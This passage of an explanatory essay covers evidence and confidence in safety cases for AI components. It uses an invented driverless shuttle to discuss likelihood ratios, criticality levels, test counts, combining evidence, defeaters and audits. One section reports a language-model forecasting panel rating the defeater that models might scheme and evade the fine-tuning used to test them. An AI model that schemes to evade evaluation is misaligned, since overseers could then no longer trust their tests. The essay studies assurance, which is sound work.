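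They decided not to report numerical ratios because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results carried over to deployment. The two people who did the weighing said that the process was valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". This seems believable, since a developer can do little with "weak confirmation" but could work out what to build next from "nine of your eleven tests are about configuration files". Still, this is the experience of two people on one safety case. It also isn't an independent trial of Bloomfield's method, because he helped to write the review, although his involvement makes the lukewarm verdict on the outputs more credible.

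### Where the probabilities come from

The assessor could calculate P(E | C) for the shuttle's clean tests because the claim specified a miss rate. The 20% doubt about the recordings was her own estimate. She could improve on it by asking how often the seller's earlier sets had lacked hard cases, or by inspecting a random sample. For a claim such as "the model lacks the stealth that matters in deployment", neither likelihood follows from the claim and nobody has a series of past cases to count, so someone has to estimate both by judgement.

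Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't describe how experts should arrive at these values. They propose a Delphi study with language models in place of human experts. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each a role, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event and then received a summary of the group's answers. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less.

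As a check, they ran the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and have since been resolved. On these questions, the model panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. Wide disagreement within the panel also tended to accompany wrong answers, though the link fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

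They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a safety case on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the concern that serious attacks may go undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and so evade the fine-tuning used to test them. Over ten repetitions, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

That consistency makes the procedure reproducible, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so we would expect them to agree whether or not they were correct. The check on Metaculus is also hard to apply here. Forecasting questions have a date and an agreed way of settling them, which a claim like "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" lacks, so nobody can find out whether 66% was a good estimate. A stronger model might forecast better, but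 there would still be no way to check its estimates for such claims.

The proposal also elicits a different quantity from the one the likelihood ratio needs. The panel estimated how probable each defeater was, and Barrett and colleagues suggest using the same method for P(C | E). The panel never had to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. A developer could ask a panel of models or people for that estimate, separately from P(E | C) so that the first answer didn't influence the second. Barrett and colleagues think a mixture of people and models would work better than models alone.

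### Numbers and false precision

Many practitioners distrust figures of this kind. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and 1 viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number.

Expressing confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious worries about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns.

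In the earlier image test, with 6 misses in 10,000 encounters, the formula gives a ratio of about 10^33 in favor of a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is useless because it accounts only for chance. No assessor could be that sure that the labels were right, or even that the developer had sent the right file.

The calculation with the 20% doubt is more useful, even though the 20% is a guess. Someone who thinks that too pessimistic can try 5%, which gives a ratio of about 8 for the 1,000 clean tests, or 1%, which gives 37. All three ratios are far below 8,500, so the assessor and the developer can disagree about the size of the doubt and still agree that it matters more than the number of tests. Few people would guess this from the words "a slight concern about the test set". A verbal judgement with its reasons is a more honest record when every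 change in the guesses changes the answer substantially, or when nobody can say what the guesses should be based on.

For the shuttle, the assessor might therefore write: "The shuttle had no misses in 1,000 recorded encounters. This favors a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by a ratio of 2.5 if the doubt about hard cases is 20%, or 37 if it is 1%. Someone other than the seller should check the recordings before the developer buys any more."

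## Setting how much evidence each level of criticality demands

The shuttle's assessor can now grade each item of evidence and judge how far it should change an opinion, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Six misses in 10,000 encounters might satisfy a town whose shuttle has a backup brake but worry a town whose shuttle has none. Engineers decide this through tailoring, in which the criticality level of a system or component determines which objectives the developer must meet, which techniques to use and how much evidence to provide.

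### Dropping objectives or changing techniques

DO-178C requires less evidence at lower levels mainly by dropping objectives, with 71 applying at level A and 26 at level D. For example, developers at level D don't have to measure how much of the code their tests cover. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision each way, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

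Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, has engineers set a program's criticality level by its worst credible failure, so a program that usually causes mild annoyance when it fails but could plausibly crash an aircraft gets the highest level.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 applies the same requirements at every level but varies the techniques it recommends for meeting them. Its software tables grade each technique for each Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from "not recommended" to "highly recommended". For instance, formal methods for specifying software have no recommendation at SIL 1 and are highly recommended at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

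Following the tables may not satisfy a regulator. The 61508 Association (2023), in a guide for people who assess software against the standard, notes that inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive don't have to accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

Dropping objectives at lower levels of criticality saves money and leaves little to argue about, but nobody has to examine the topics those objectives covered. Changing the techniques instead still requires someone to examine every topic, though the developer and assessor may disagree about whether a less rigorous technique is good enough.

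### How other sectors connect evidence to risk

British air traffic control has levels for the evidence itself. SW 01 is the software part of CAP 670, the Civil Aviation Authority's requirements for air traffic services. The CAA made it mandatory in December 2002 to reduce the risks of deploying software to a tolerable level. According to *CAP670 / SW01*, a page by the programming tools vendor AdaCore, SW 01 defines Assurance Evidence Levels based on the severity classes in ESARR 4, a European air traffic requirement. Providers must supply more evidence when the possible effect is more severe.

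This freedom to choose the evidence caused confusion. The CAA later found that air traffic providers agreed with the principles but were unclear how to meet the objectives, so it planned guidance on suitable arguments and types of evidence. It also described cases in which a provider can change equipment without an SW 01 argument if it gives a structured justification for leaving the argument out.

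The 2022 evidence standards from NICE, which advises the English health service, sort digital health products by what they do. Tier A covers tools that save staff time, tier B covers apps that give people health information, and tier C covers software that diagnoses or treats. Only tier C products need a study showing that they are effective. The standards help buyers judge value as well as risk, so they would be a poor substitute for a safety case.

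ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in cars and is used alongside ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 assigns a level based on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The level determines which methods the standard recommends. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle and presents evidence that the component meets them. Harm from the driverless shuttle would be rated harder to avoid than harm from a car, because nobody aboard can take over the steering.

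None of these levels depends on whether anyone would notice the failure as it happened. That matters for a neural network, which can be wrong without any outward sign. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, includes it:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
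| Monitors or people can detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

The shuttle's detector would be in the bottom row in version B, since a report of "no pedestrian" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. In version A, the backup brake can react to someone the detector misses, which is an argument for the top row. Adelard also rates risk by autonomy, from low for a system that only informs people to high for one that acts alone. The ratings are relative, and an advisory system could still be dangerous if it misled a reactor's operators. The tables leave out failure rates because nobody can estimate them well for many AI components.

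The number of copies in use matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that minor risks can become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale. Suppose the invented shuttle meets 6,500 pedestrians a year and leaves 1 in 100,000 unprotected. One shuttle would leave a person unprotected about every 15 years, but a thousand with the same detector would leave 65 people unprotected every year. Aviation accounts for this by requiring that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. A town that set its target per encounter would have to tighten it as the fleet grew.

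### Keeping every objective

The Safety Critical Systems Club considered dropping some objectives for autonomous systems at some levels of criticality, but chose to keep them all and vary the effort and amount of evidence behind each one. The club says that the way it derived the objectives suggests they are all relevant at every level, and that comparisons with other guidance support this.

Those comparisons show that other experts also worry about data, testing and unfamiliar inputs, but they are fairly weak support for requiring attention to these topics when a failure would do little harm. A better reason is that the objectives for a learned component depend on one another. If nobody has checked that the data suit the task, a good test score is hard to interpret at any level of criticality.

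The club has developers set and justify separate criticality levels for the learned computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform, such as a vehicle. A low-criticality computation can be part of a high-criticality vehicle if something else protects people from the computation's errors. But the club would find it highly unusual for a low-criticality architecture to contain a high-criticality computation.

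For some objectives, the developer can use an existing scale. Aviation already grades software tools by how much trust engineers place in them, and the club suggests using those grades for the software that prepares the data. For many other objectives, there is no settled practice. The club would have developers list the techniques they didn't use that could plausibly have added confidence, and explain why they didn't use them. An independent reviewer can then judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. At high criticality, the explanations have to be very strong.

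The shuttle's developer might write, "We didn't measure which artificial neurons the tests activated, because our earlier trials found no relation between that measure and missed pedestrians." A reviewer could then ask to see the trials. "We didn't have time" would also be honest, and might be enough for a detector with a reliable backup, but it gives the reviewer no reason to think the technique would have found no problems.

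### "Basic" and "Very High"

The club illustrates its approach with two levels. "Basic" is the likely minimum in practically every circumstance, and suits a computation of very low criticality, such as one that a high-integrity subsystem monitors. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. Developers can add levels in between. Three of the objectives look like this:

| Objective | Basic | Added at Very High |
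|---|---|---|
| COM1-3: the data capture the required behaviour | 2 of 6 activities: document how the data relate to the operating domain; check typical samples | Explore the data with domain experts; check outliers; check for rare but important events; add data that protect against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the system) |
| COM2-1: functional requirements are defined and satisfied | 1 of 4: test that the algorithm meets them | Document the test cases formally; use independent testers; test the platform as well as the computation |
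| COM2-5: the tests cover enough | 1 of 8: cover the inputs expected in operation | Cover theoretically possible inputs, failure conditions, attacks and the algorithm's internals; use formal methods to justify claims about behaviour; repeat tests enough where rewards vary by chance or environments change |

The other computation-level objectives follow the same pattern. Excluding the two that only refer to aviation standards for software and hardware, there are 79 activities at Very High, and 22 of those remain at Basic, including at least one for each objective.

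The club put these lists in an appendix because it has less confidence in them than in the objectives. The lists also give only the titles of the activities. "Suitably covers the operational input domain" doesn't specify how many tests or which conditions, so two assessors could agree on the level and demand very different amounts of work.

Protecting against data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training, and measuring performance on an independent dataset both appear only at Very High. These choices are questionable, because a score inflated by leakage is poor evidence even about a harmless system. If a safety case relies on a test result, it seems sensible to require both checks at every level. Developers of low-criticality systems can still save money by running smaller tests and using less independent testers.

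Version A of the shuttle is nearer to Basic because its brake backs up the detector, and version B is nearer to Very High. The developer's own staff ran the image test, which is acceptable for COM2-1 at Basic but not at Very High. Two of the eight activities under COM2-5 mainly concern systems that learn from rewards or work in changing environments, so the developer would have to explain whether those two apply to a detector trained on labelled images.

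Even version A fails COM2-5, because the image test took place entirely in daylight and the shuttle also runs after dark. Covering the expected inputs is the one activity that the Basic level still requires, so the gap is a failure even at lower criticality.

### How many tests without a miss?

"Suitably covers" has no number, so the assessor has to work one out. Suppose the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that the detector's miss rate is at most *p*, and the detector passes every test.

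1. A detector with miss rate *p* finds any one pedestrian with probability 1 − *p*.
2. If the tests are independent, it finds *n* pedestrians in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. For 95% confidence, a detector that only just reaches the limit should have at most a 5% chance of such a run, so (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), where both logarithms are negative. For small *p*, this is about 3 ÷ *p*.

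| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Target miss rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tests needed without a miss | 2,995 | 299,572 |
| Time at the trial's pace of 500 encounters in four weeks | 24 weeks | 46 years |
| Miss rate that gives a 90% chance of passing | About 1 in 28,000 | About 1 in 2.8 million |

As the bottom row shows, a detector that only just meets its target will almost certainly miss someone during the test and fail. A detector has to be about 28 times better than the target to have a 90% chance of passing. The developer can allow for a few misses by planning a longer test. For version A, allowing one miss requires about 4,740 encounters, and allowing six requires about 11,800. The original image test had six misses in 10,000 encounters, so it falls a little short of 95% confidence even if we ignore its lack of night scenes.

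"95% confidence" describes how rarely a bad detector would pass, not the probability that the claim is true.

The formula also needs several assumptions:

- The encounters are independent. If 300 commuters each appear about ten times, and the detector either always or never finds a particular person, the team has really tested 300 people. A clean run then supports a miss rate of only about 1 in 100.
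- The encounters are a fair sample of those on the route.
- Someone would have noticed and recorded every miss.
- The detector, camera and software don't change during or after the test.
- The team fixed the number of tests beforehand and reports them all.

The fourth assumption causes the most trouble for learned components. A programmer can often correct a fault in ordinary code with a local change. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a companion report for the nuclear regulator, notes that retraining can alter a model's behaviour on every input, so the developer has to repeat all the tests. If version B's detector misses someone in year 40 and the team retrains it, they have to restart the count from zero.

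Recording encounters is faster than running trials. The crew filmed 10,000 encounters in three months, so it could film enough for version B in about seven and a half years. Generating streets by computer is faster still, but the assessor then needs evidence that they resemble real ones. By the same arithmetic, an aircraft function that may fail catastrophically only once in a billion hours would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

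Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence in a system. Engineers also need a thorough understanding of how the system works inside, which they mostly lack for neural networks.

### Does a more rigorous process prevent failures?

Tailoring is based on the assumption that a more rigorous process leaves fewer dangerous faults. The best support for this assumption is aviation's record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification, the work of showing that a design and its implementation satisfy the safety requirements. The industry mostly used elementary methods such as code review, static analysis and testing, and applied them slowly and at great expense. EASA and the FAA likewise write in a report that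 the aviation standards have met current safety needs.

The record is good evidence that the whole package works. It is much weaker evidence that each added objective makes software safer, because it contains no comparison of the same program built to level A and to level D. Trained pilots, duplicated equipment and cautious design also deserve some of the credit.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents that did happen to the stage where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Its developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in one sensor. These accidents are a warning about learned components, because a neural network's training data take the place of many of the requirements. The shuttle's developer therefore has the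 least to check against at the same stage that has failed in aviation.

Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that nobody can turn an everyday system into a critical one by trying harder, because critical systems need different methods. This is a problem for any scheme that only requires more of the same tests as criticality rises, and a reason to examine which techniques are available at the top level.

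Adelard finds that the strongest kinds of evidence are largely missing for AI systems. The British nuclear industry justifies computer systems by showing excellent production and by using independent measures to build confidence in the result. Good production works partly because developers can catch faults from earlier stages at each stage of development. This is hard with a neural network because nobody can trace a requirement to its weights. Good practice for training models is also unsettled, and may go out of date soon after anyone writes it down.

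The independent measures are also less effective for neural networks. Static analysis can show that the program running the network won't crash, but it can't show whether the network will miss pedestrians. Most of what remains is black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The tester can't assume that the network will behave correctly on an image that falls between two others it got right.

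Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. Strictly, its arguments are about whether anyone can demonstrate that reliability. Version B's detector might miss only 1 person in a million, but the developer would still have no practical way to show it. An assessor would have to treat that detector the same as one that missed more people.

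The conclusion is also an expert judgement, without a measured comparison to support it. It agrees closely with Bloomfield and Rushby, but the two sources aren't fully independent. Bloomfield was lead author on an earlier study for the same regulator, and Adelard's reports build on that study.

Others are a little more hopeful. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, accept that there are gaps between what assurance achieves for AI and for conventional critical systems, but think that extensions to the usual methods, combined in one framework, may partly reduce them. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, maintain that existing safety processes still apply but need additions where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

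A completed "Very High" list is therefore less reassuring than it looks. For example, the list includes formal methods, but nobody can write a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The developer could prove something narrower, such as that small changes in brightness don't alter the result for certain images, and mark the item complete. That proof would be real evidence about brightness but would give little support to the claim that the detector misses at most 1 person in 100,000.

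### Lowering the criticality of the learned part

When the evidence can't reach the required level, engineers can change the system so that less depends on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a simpler component that checks the main one as it runs. Engineers can apply the stronger methods to the guard. This works well where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For instance, the shuttle's brake only has to stop the shuttle for anything solid in its path, so it doesn't need to recognise a person.

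Version A appears to need far fewer tests. Version B needs 299,572 tests without a miss, while the detector in version A needs 2,995. The brake in version A also has to save at least 99 of every 100 people whom the detector misses. Showing this takes 299 tests without a failure, by the same formula, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99). Version A therefore needs 3,294 tests in total, about a ninetieth of the number for version B. The confidence is slightly lower, at 90% or more for the two claims together, because either set of tests could have passed by luck.

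But the 299 tests have to use people the detector misses. If it misses 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 299,000 ordinary encounters to find 299 of them, and nearly all the reduction in testing would disappear. The team can avoid this by testing the brake with the detector switched off, but then it has to argue that the people the detector misses are no harder for the brake than anyone else. That is plausible if the brake uses radar, since a dark coat against a dark hedge hides a person from a camera but not from radar. Heavy rain might affect both sensors, so the team should also run tests in heavy rain.

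Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about adding a second, independently developed component and comparing results. They have little doubt that this improves reliability overall, but say it is very hard to show how much it helps in a particular case, because engineers can't simply assume that the two components fail independently.

Guards can also make a system less useful. A brake that stops a vehicle for every cardboard box may be safe, but passengers will stop using the vehicle. Adelard recognises that restrictions can become so strict that an AI component loses its advantage over conventional equipment, and it lists how much risk monitors and guards can remove as a subject for research. It recommends starting with AI that has minimal effect on safety, then moving on to components that the surrounding system can keep within bounds. Fully autonomous systems should come only after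 assessors have tried their methods on systems with limited control.

Adelard also advises against using discrete levels to rate how difficult an AI system is to assure, because the difficulty depends on the kind of model and may change as methods improve. An assessor can still use levels for criticality, setting the level by the harm a failure could do and then describing in words how close the available methods come to meeting that level's requirements.

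A developer who can't come close to meeting the demands of a criticality level may still be able to justify using the system. British nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and Adelard notes that an AI system may remove more risk than it adds. For example, using a robot that makes occasional mistakes in a contaminated building might be preferable to sending people in. The developer must show that the remaining risk is tolerable and carefully compare the system with the alternatives, so the argument is harder to make for a shuttle that replaces a bus with a good driver.

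How much evidence the town should demand also depends on what it is deciding. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to consider the criticality of the decision as well as the system's, including how much harm could occur before anyone noticed a mistake and whether people could reverse it. A four-week trial with a safety driver is a smaller commitment than permanent service without one. On the present evidence for version B, the assessor might refuse permission for driverless service but approve the trial, provided it runs only in daylight and the safety driver can always stop in time.

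## Combining evidence and recording the judgement

A decision to approve a shuttle trial or refuse driverless service depends on several items of evidence, and an assessor should combine them according to how they support the claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) separates alternative arguments from complementary ones. In an alternative argument, each item supports the claim by itself, so if one proves worthless, the others still count. Tests and formal verification, for example, might each support the claim that a system is fit for use. In a complementary argument, each item covers only part of the claim, so the claim needs them all. The case for version A of the invented shuttle, for example, needs evidence that the detector is good, that the backup brake is good, and that the two don't fail together.

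Doubts accumulate in a complementary argument. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each supported claim to get the confidence in the top one. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of three claims is about 86% sure of all three, and with ten such claims the confidence falls to about 60%. Multiplying is valid only if the doubts are independent. If they might not be, the assessor can add the doubts instead, and three doubts of 5% still leave at least 85% confidence.

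Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to aim for about the same high confidence in every claim. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure of the detector and 99% sure of the brake, but only 70% sure that they don't fail together. Multiplying the three gives 69%, and perfect evidence about the detector and brake would raise it only to 70%.

In an alternative argument, extra items of evidence reduce doubt if they would go wrong for different reasons, but the number of items doesn't show whether this is the case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that duplicated components may share software, calibration or a power supply. Similarly, two test reports can rely on the same dataset.

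### Two clean campaigns

In the earlier example, the shuttle's detector missed no pedestrians in 1,000 recorded encounters, but there was a 20% chance that the seller had removed the hard cases. The result favoured a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The developer now tests the detector on another 1,000 recordings, and it again misses none. Taken alone, the second test also has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

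If the recordings come from unconnected sellers, the assessor can multiply the ratios, and 2.47 × 2.47 ≈ 6.1. If one seller edited both sets in the same way, there is only one doubt, and it affects both results:

1. For the better detector, two clean campaigns are certain if the seller removed the hard cases, and have probability 0.368² ≈ 0.135 if not. The total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.135 ≈ 0.308.
2. For the worse detector, the total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.000043² ≈ 0.200.
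3. The joint ratio is 0.308 ÷ 0.200 ≈ 1.5.

| Chance that a set has no hard cases | One clean campaign | Two, with separate doubts | Two, with one shared doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 37 | About 1,400 | 14 |

When the same doubt applies to both test campaigns, 2,000 clean tests support the claim less than the first 1,000 did. The calculation takes the claim to mean exactly 1 miss in 1,000, so further clean results make it more likely that the test set is easy. An assessor who began with even odds on the two detectors and a 20% chance that the recordings have no hard cases would raise that chance to 58% after the first campaign and 79% after the second.

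The claim also covers better detectors, but for a detector that misses 1 in 100,000, the ratio stays at about 5 after either campaign, so the second campaign still brings no benefit.

One miss in the second campaign would have strengthened the developer's case. In this model, a test set without hard cases produces no misses, so a miss would rule out the possibility that the set lacked them and raise the ratio to about 7 million. That figure leaves out every other doubt, but the miss would at least show that the test could reveal the detector's failures.

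### Diverse evidence for airborne software

One way to avoid shared flaws is to collect different kinds of evidence. Standish's Dstl-sponsored doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (2020), examined whether varied evidence could support airborne software that lacks full process evidence.

Standish arranges the evidence as a tree. Experts rate each item for quality and contribution (how much it matters to the judgement above it). They rate each group for sufficiency (how much of the necessary evidence it contains) and independence. Fuzzy logic converts these ratings into a confidence score out of 100 and then into the aviation levels from A to E. It allows a score to belong partly to two levels, so a score of 75 is half in level A and half in level B. The tool also accounts for the cost of each improvement.

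He tried the method on four existing systems, with hypothetical target levels.

| System | Target | First score | Final score | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 45 | 76 | 0.6 in A, 0.4 in B |
| B | A | 75 | 79 | 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B |
| C | B | 45 | 51 | 0.1 in C, 0.9 in D |
| D | C | 39 | 57 | 0.7 in C, 0.3 in D |

System A rose from 58 to 74 when Standish added service records from two countries trialling it. System C stayed far below its target because there was little other evidence, and he says such a system might operate only under a limited clearance.

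Standish concludes that diverse evidence can achieve the same level of compliance as a full process-based approach. He measured compliance on his own scale, using ratings from experts. The systems were prototypes or research equipment, and some of the evidence was what experts would expect to find. He didn't compare the later failures of systems approved by each route. The case studies therefore show that experts could reasonably accept diverse evidence, but not that the resulting systems would be equally safe.

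The scores also depend heavily on the ratings for independence. System B's final score of 79 is higher than that of any of its four branches of evidence, which range from 58 to 77. That is reasonable for alternative evidence with separate flaws, but too high if the branches share a flaw. For system A, the first country's service records added 5 points and the second country's added 11. If both countries had used a reporting form that left out brief faults, the second set should have added little to the score, like the second campaign from the same seller.

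He found that small improvements to several high-contribution items can raise confidence more than a large improvement to one low-contribution item, which is useful to know even without the scores. In a small worked example, raising the quality of one low-contribution item from 30 to 70 moved a group's confidence only from 42 to 43, while raising four high-contribution items from 30 to 40 moved it to 48.

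The finding of equivalence doesn't transfer easily to learned models. None of the tree's seven branches is about training data. Service records were important for three of the four systems, but a learned model's record may be weak evidence about the model after retraining. Neural networks also have no settled "full process" against which to measure equivalence. The case for seeking evidence with different weaknesses still holds.

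### One verdict from many items

The assessor has to reach a verdict from all the evidence. They can base it on the weakest item, balance the items with a weighted score as in Standish's method, or write an argument.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, let the weakest item decide. Their assessors grade 41 topics from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). Each topic gets a grade for process, based on interviews, and another for outcomes, based on data, code and other artefacts. The grades determine a rating for each stage of the system's life:

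- Rating 1: the assessors lack the access to grade at least one topic.
- Rating 2: at least one grade is 1.
- Rating 3: the lowest grade is 2.
- Rating 4: every grade is 3 or 4.

The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating. Applied to the shuttle, with invented grades, the rules give this result:

| Stage | Lowest grade | Stage rating |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition and problem formulation | 3 | 4 |
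| Data collection and processing | 2: nearly all footage is from summer afternoons | 3 |
| Statistical modelling | 3 | 4 |
| Testing and validation | 1: no tests after dark | 2 |
| Deployment and monitoring | 3 | 4 |

The shuttle gets an overall rating of 2. The stage ratings average 3.4, but reporting that figure would obscure the missing night tests because of good work elsewhere. If the developer withheld its monitoring logs, the ratings for the last stage and the whole system would drop to 1. A rating of 1 means the assessors couldn't tell, so averaging it with the others makes no sense.

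The weakest-item rule has drawbacks too. One lagging grade out of 82 gives the same rating as 82 lagging grades. Every topic counts equally, so poor records of meetings with residents could lower the shuttle's rating as far as the missing night tests do. The rule also works badly for alternative evidence. Adding a small, weak trial to a strong image test would lower the rating, which gives the developer a reason to leave the trial out.

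A weighted score can reflect the importance of each item and give credit for extra support, but it also lets good results in one area compensate for a fatal gap in another. A written argument lets the writer treat each part differently and explain why, but it takes longer to read, and a skilled writer can make a weak case sound convincing. There is no agreed formula. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for quantifying confidence, which between them used at least three kinds of mathematics.

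A sensible compromise is to make the verdict no stronger than the weakest claim when every claim has to hold, and to use likelihood ratios or grades to combine items of evidence that separately support one claim. Assessors can then explain in a short written argument which claims must all hold and which items separately support the same claim.

Kim and colleagues have tested their method only lightly. They interviewed 4 people about a document-tagging tool that a firm had already retired, and 7 about a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. Even so, the interviews revealed that one team had built "something that no one was asking for" and that a user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people. Six experts then heard a 10-minute presentation and mostly thought the method was sound, though one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI.

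The researchers did not collect either tool's data, performance results or documentation. The outcome half of the grading is therefore largely untested, and both tools would probably have received a rating of 1 under the method's rules.

### Contrary evidence and defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them. The right response depends on which of these it targets. Suppose that in a careful night test, the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians in 9 of 500 encounters. This is strong evidence against the claim that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 after dark, and another thousand summer images would not answer it. The developer can improve the detector and repeat the test, or limit the claim to daylight.

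The worry that the seller removed hard cases is different because it weakens the test that was supposed to show that the detector doesn't miss people, but gives no reason to think that it does. Only evidence about the recordings can resolve this worry.

Standish classes an item as counter-evidence if its quality falls below a chosen threshold. He suggests improving that item first, then adding related items, then strengthening evidence elsewhere in the group. This is reasonable for a thin or badly documented report. But poor evidence for a claim isn't the same as good evidence against it, and an assessor who applied these steps to the night test could overlook a real danger because of favourable results elsewhere.

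Standish also warns against adjusting the ratings until the system reaches its target, because knowing that a system can't reach it is useful. Dated entries in a register make such adjustments visible. Each defeater also needs a status: open, answered by a named item of evidence, or accepted by a named person who gives a reason. Answered defeaters should stay in the register because a later change may invalidate the answer.

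### When evidence expires

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It warns that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems change often. Each certificate should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status automatically when one of them changes materially.

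Brundage and colleagues also propose that faster-changing things be checked more often. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and new releases and serious incidents as they occur. Automated monitoring would track the model's behaviour continuously. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on how large a change must be before a system needs a new certificate.

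A change rarely affects every item. For the shuttle, the register might include this table:

| Change | Items that lapse | Items that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The team retrains the detector | Image test, simulation, four-week trial, maps of what influenced detections | Proof about the braking program, review of the test labels |
| A mechanic fits a new camera lens | Image test and trial, as evidence about the shuttle in service | Proof, label review |
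| The town adds a route past a school | None for the old route; the image test and trial don't yet cover the new one | Proof, label review |
| A programmer rewrites the braking program | Proof, simulation, the trial's results on braking | Image test, maps, label review |

A lapsed item isn't worthless, but the assessor can't keep it at its old grade without evidence that the change made no difference.

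### Independence and access

Who produced a test result affects its value as evidence, because a developer may not report bad results. Suppose the shuttle's developer runs three separate campaigns of 100 encounters and reports only the best. The chance of at least one campaign with no misses is about 75% for a detector that misses 1 in 100, and 99.9% for one that misses 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio for a reported campaign with no misses is then only 1.3. It would have been 2.5 if the developer had run a single campaign and reported it whatever the result, even though the two reports could look identical.

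*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the civil rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, places assessments on two scales, independence and specificity. Specificity runs from an open search for harms to a check against a fixed measure. The shuttle examples in this matrix are invented.

| | Low independence: the developer | Medium: a credible outsider with little stake in the result | High: an outsider free to choose the questions and publish the answers |
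|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: any harm | Staff ride the shuttle and note anything odd | A consultant does the same | A disability group rides unannounced |
| Structured: a set list of harms | Staff work through a hazard list | An engineering firm works through the list | A university team works through its own list |
| Focused: one harm | Staff study missed wheelchair users | A hired laboratory studies them | Accident investigators study a collision |
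| Specific: one harm and a fixed measure | The image test | A hired laboratory repeats the image test | A regulator uses its own secret images |

The best cell depends on the purpose. The image test gives a precise miss rate, but the disability group is more likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to measure. The developer's staff have better access to the system than most outsiders. Bogen recommends that assessors set the range of acceptable results before the test and disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they examined.

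Brundage and colleagues try to combine independence with deep access. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels are unrelated to criticality, and a high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since auditors could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
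| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an interface, and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
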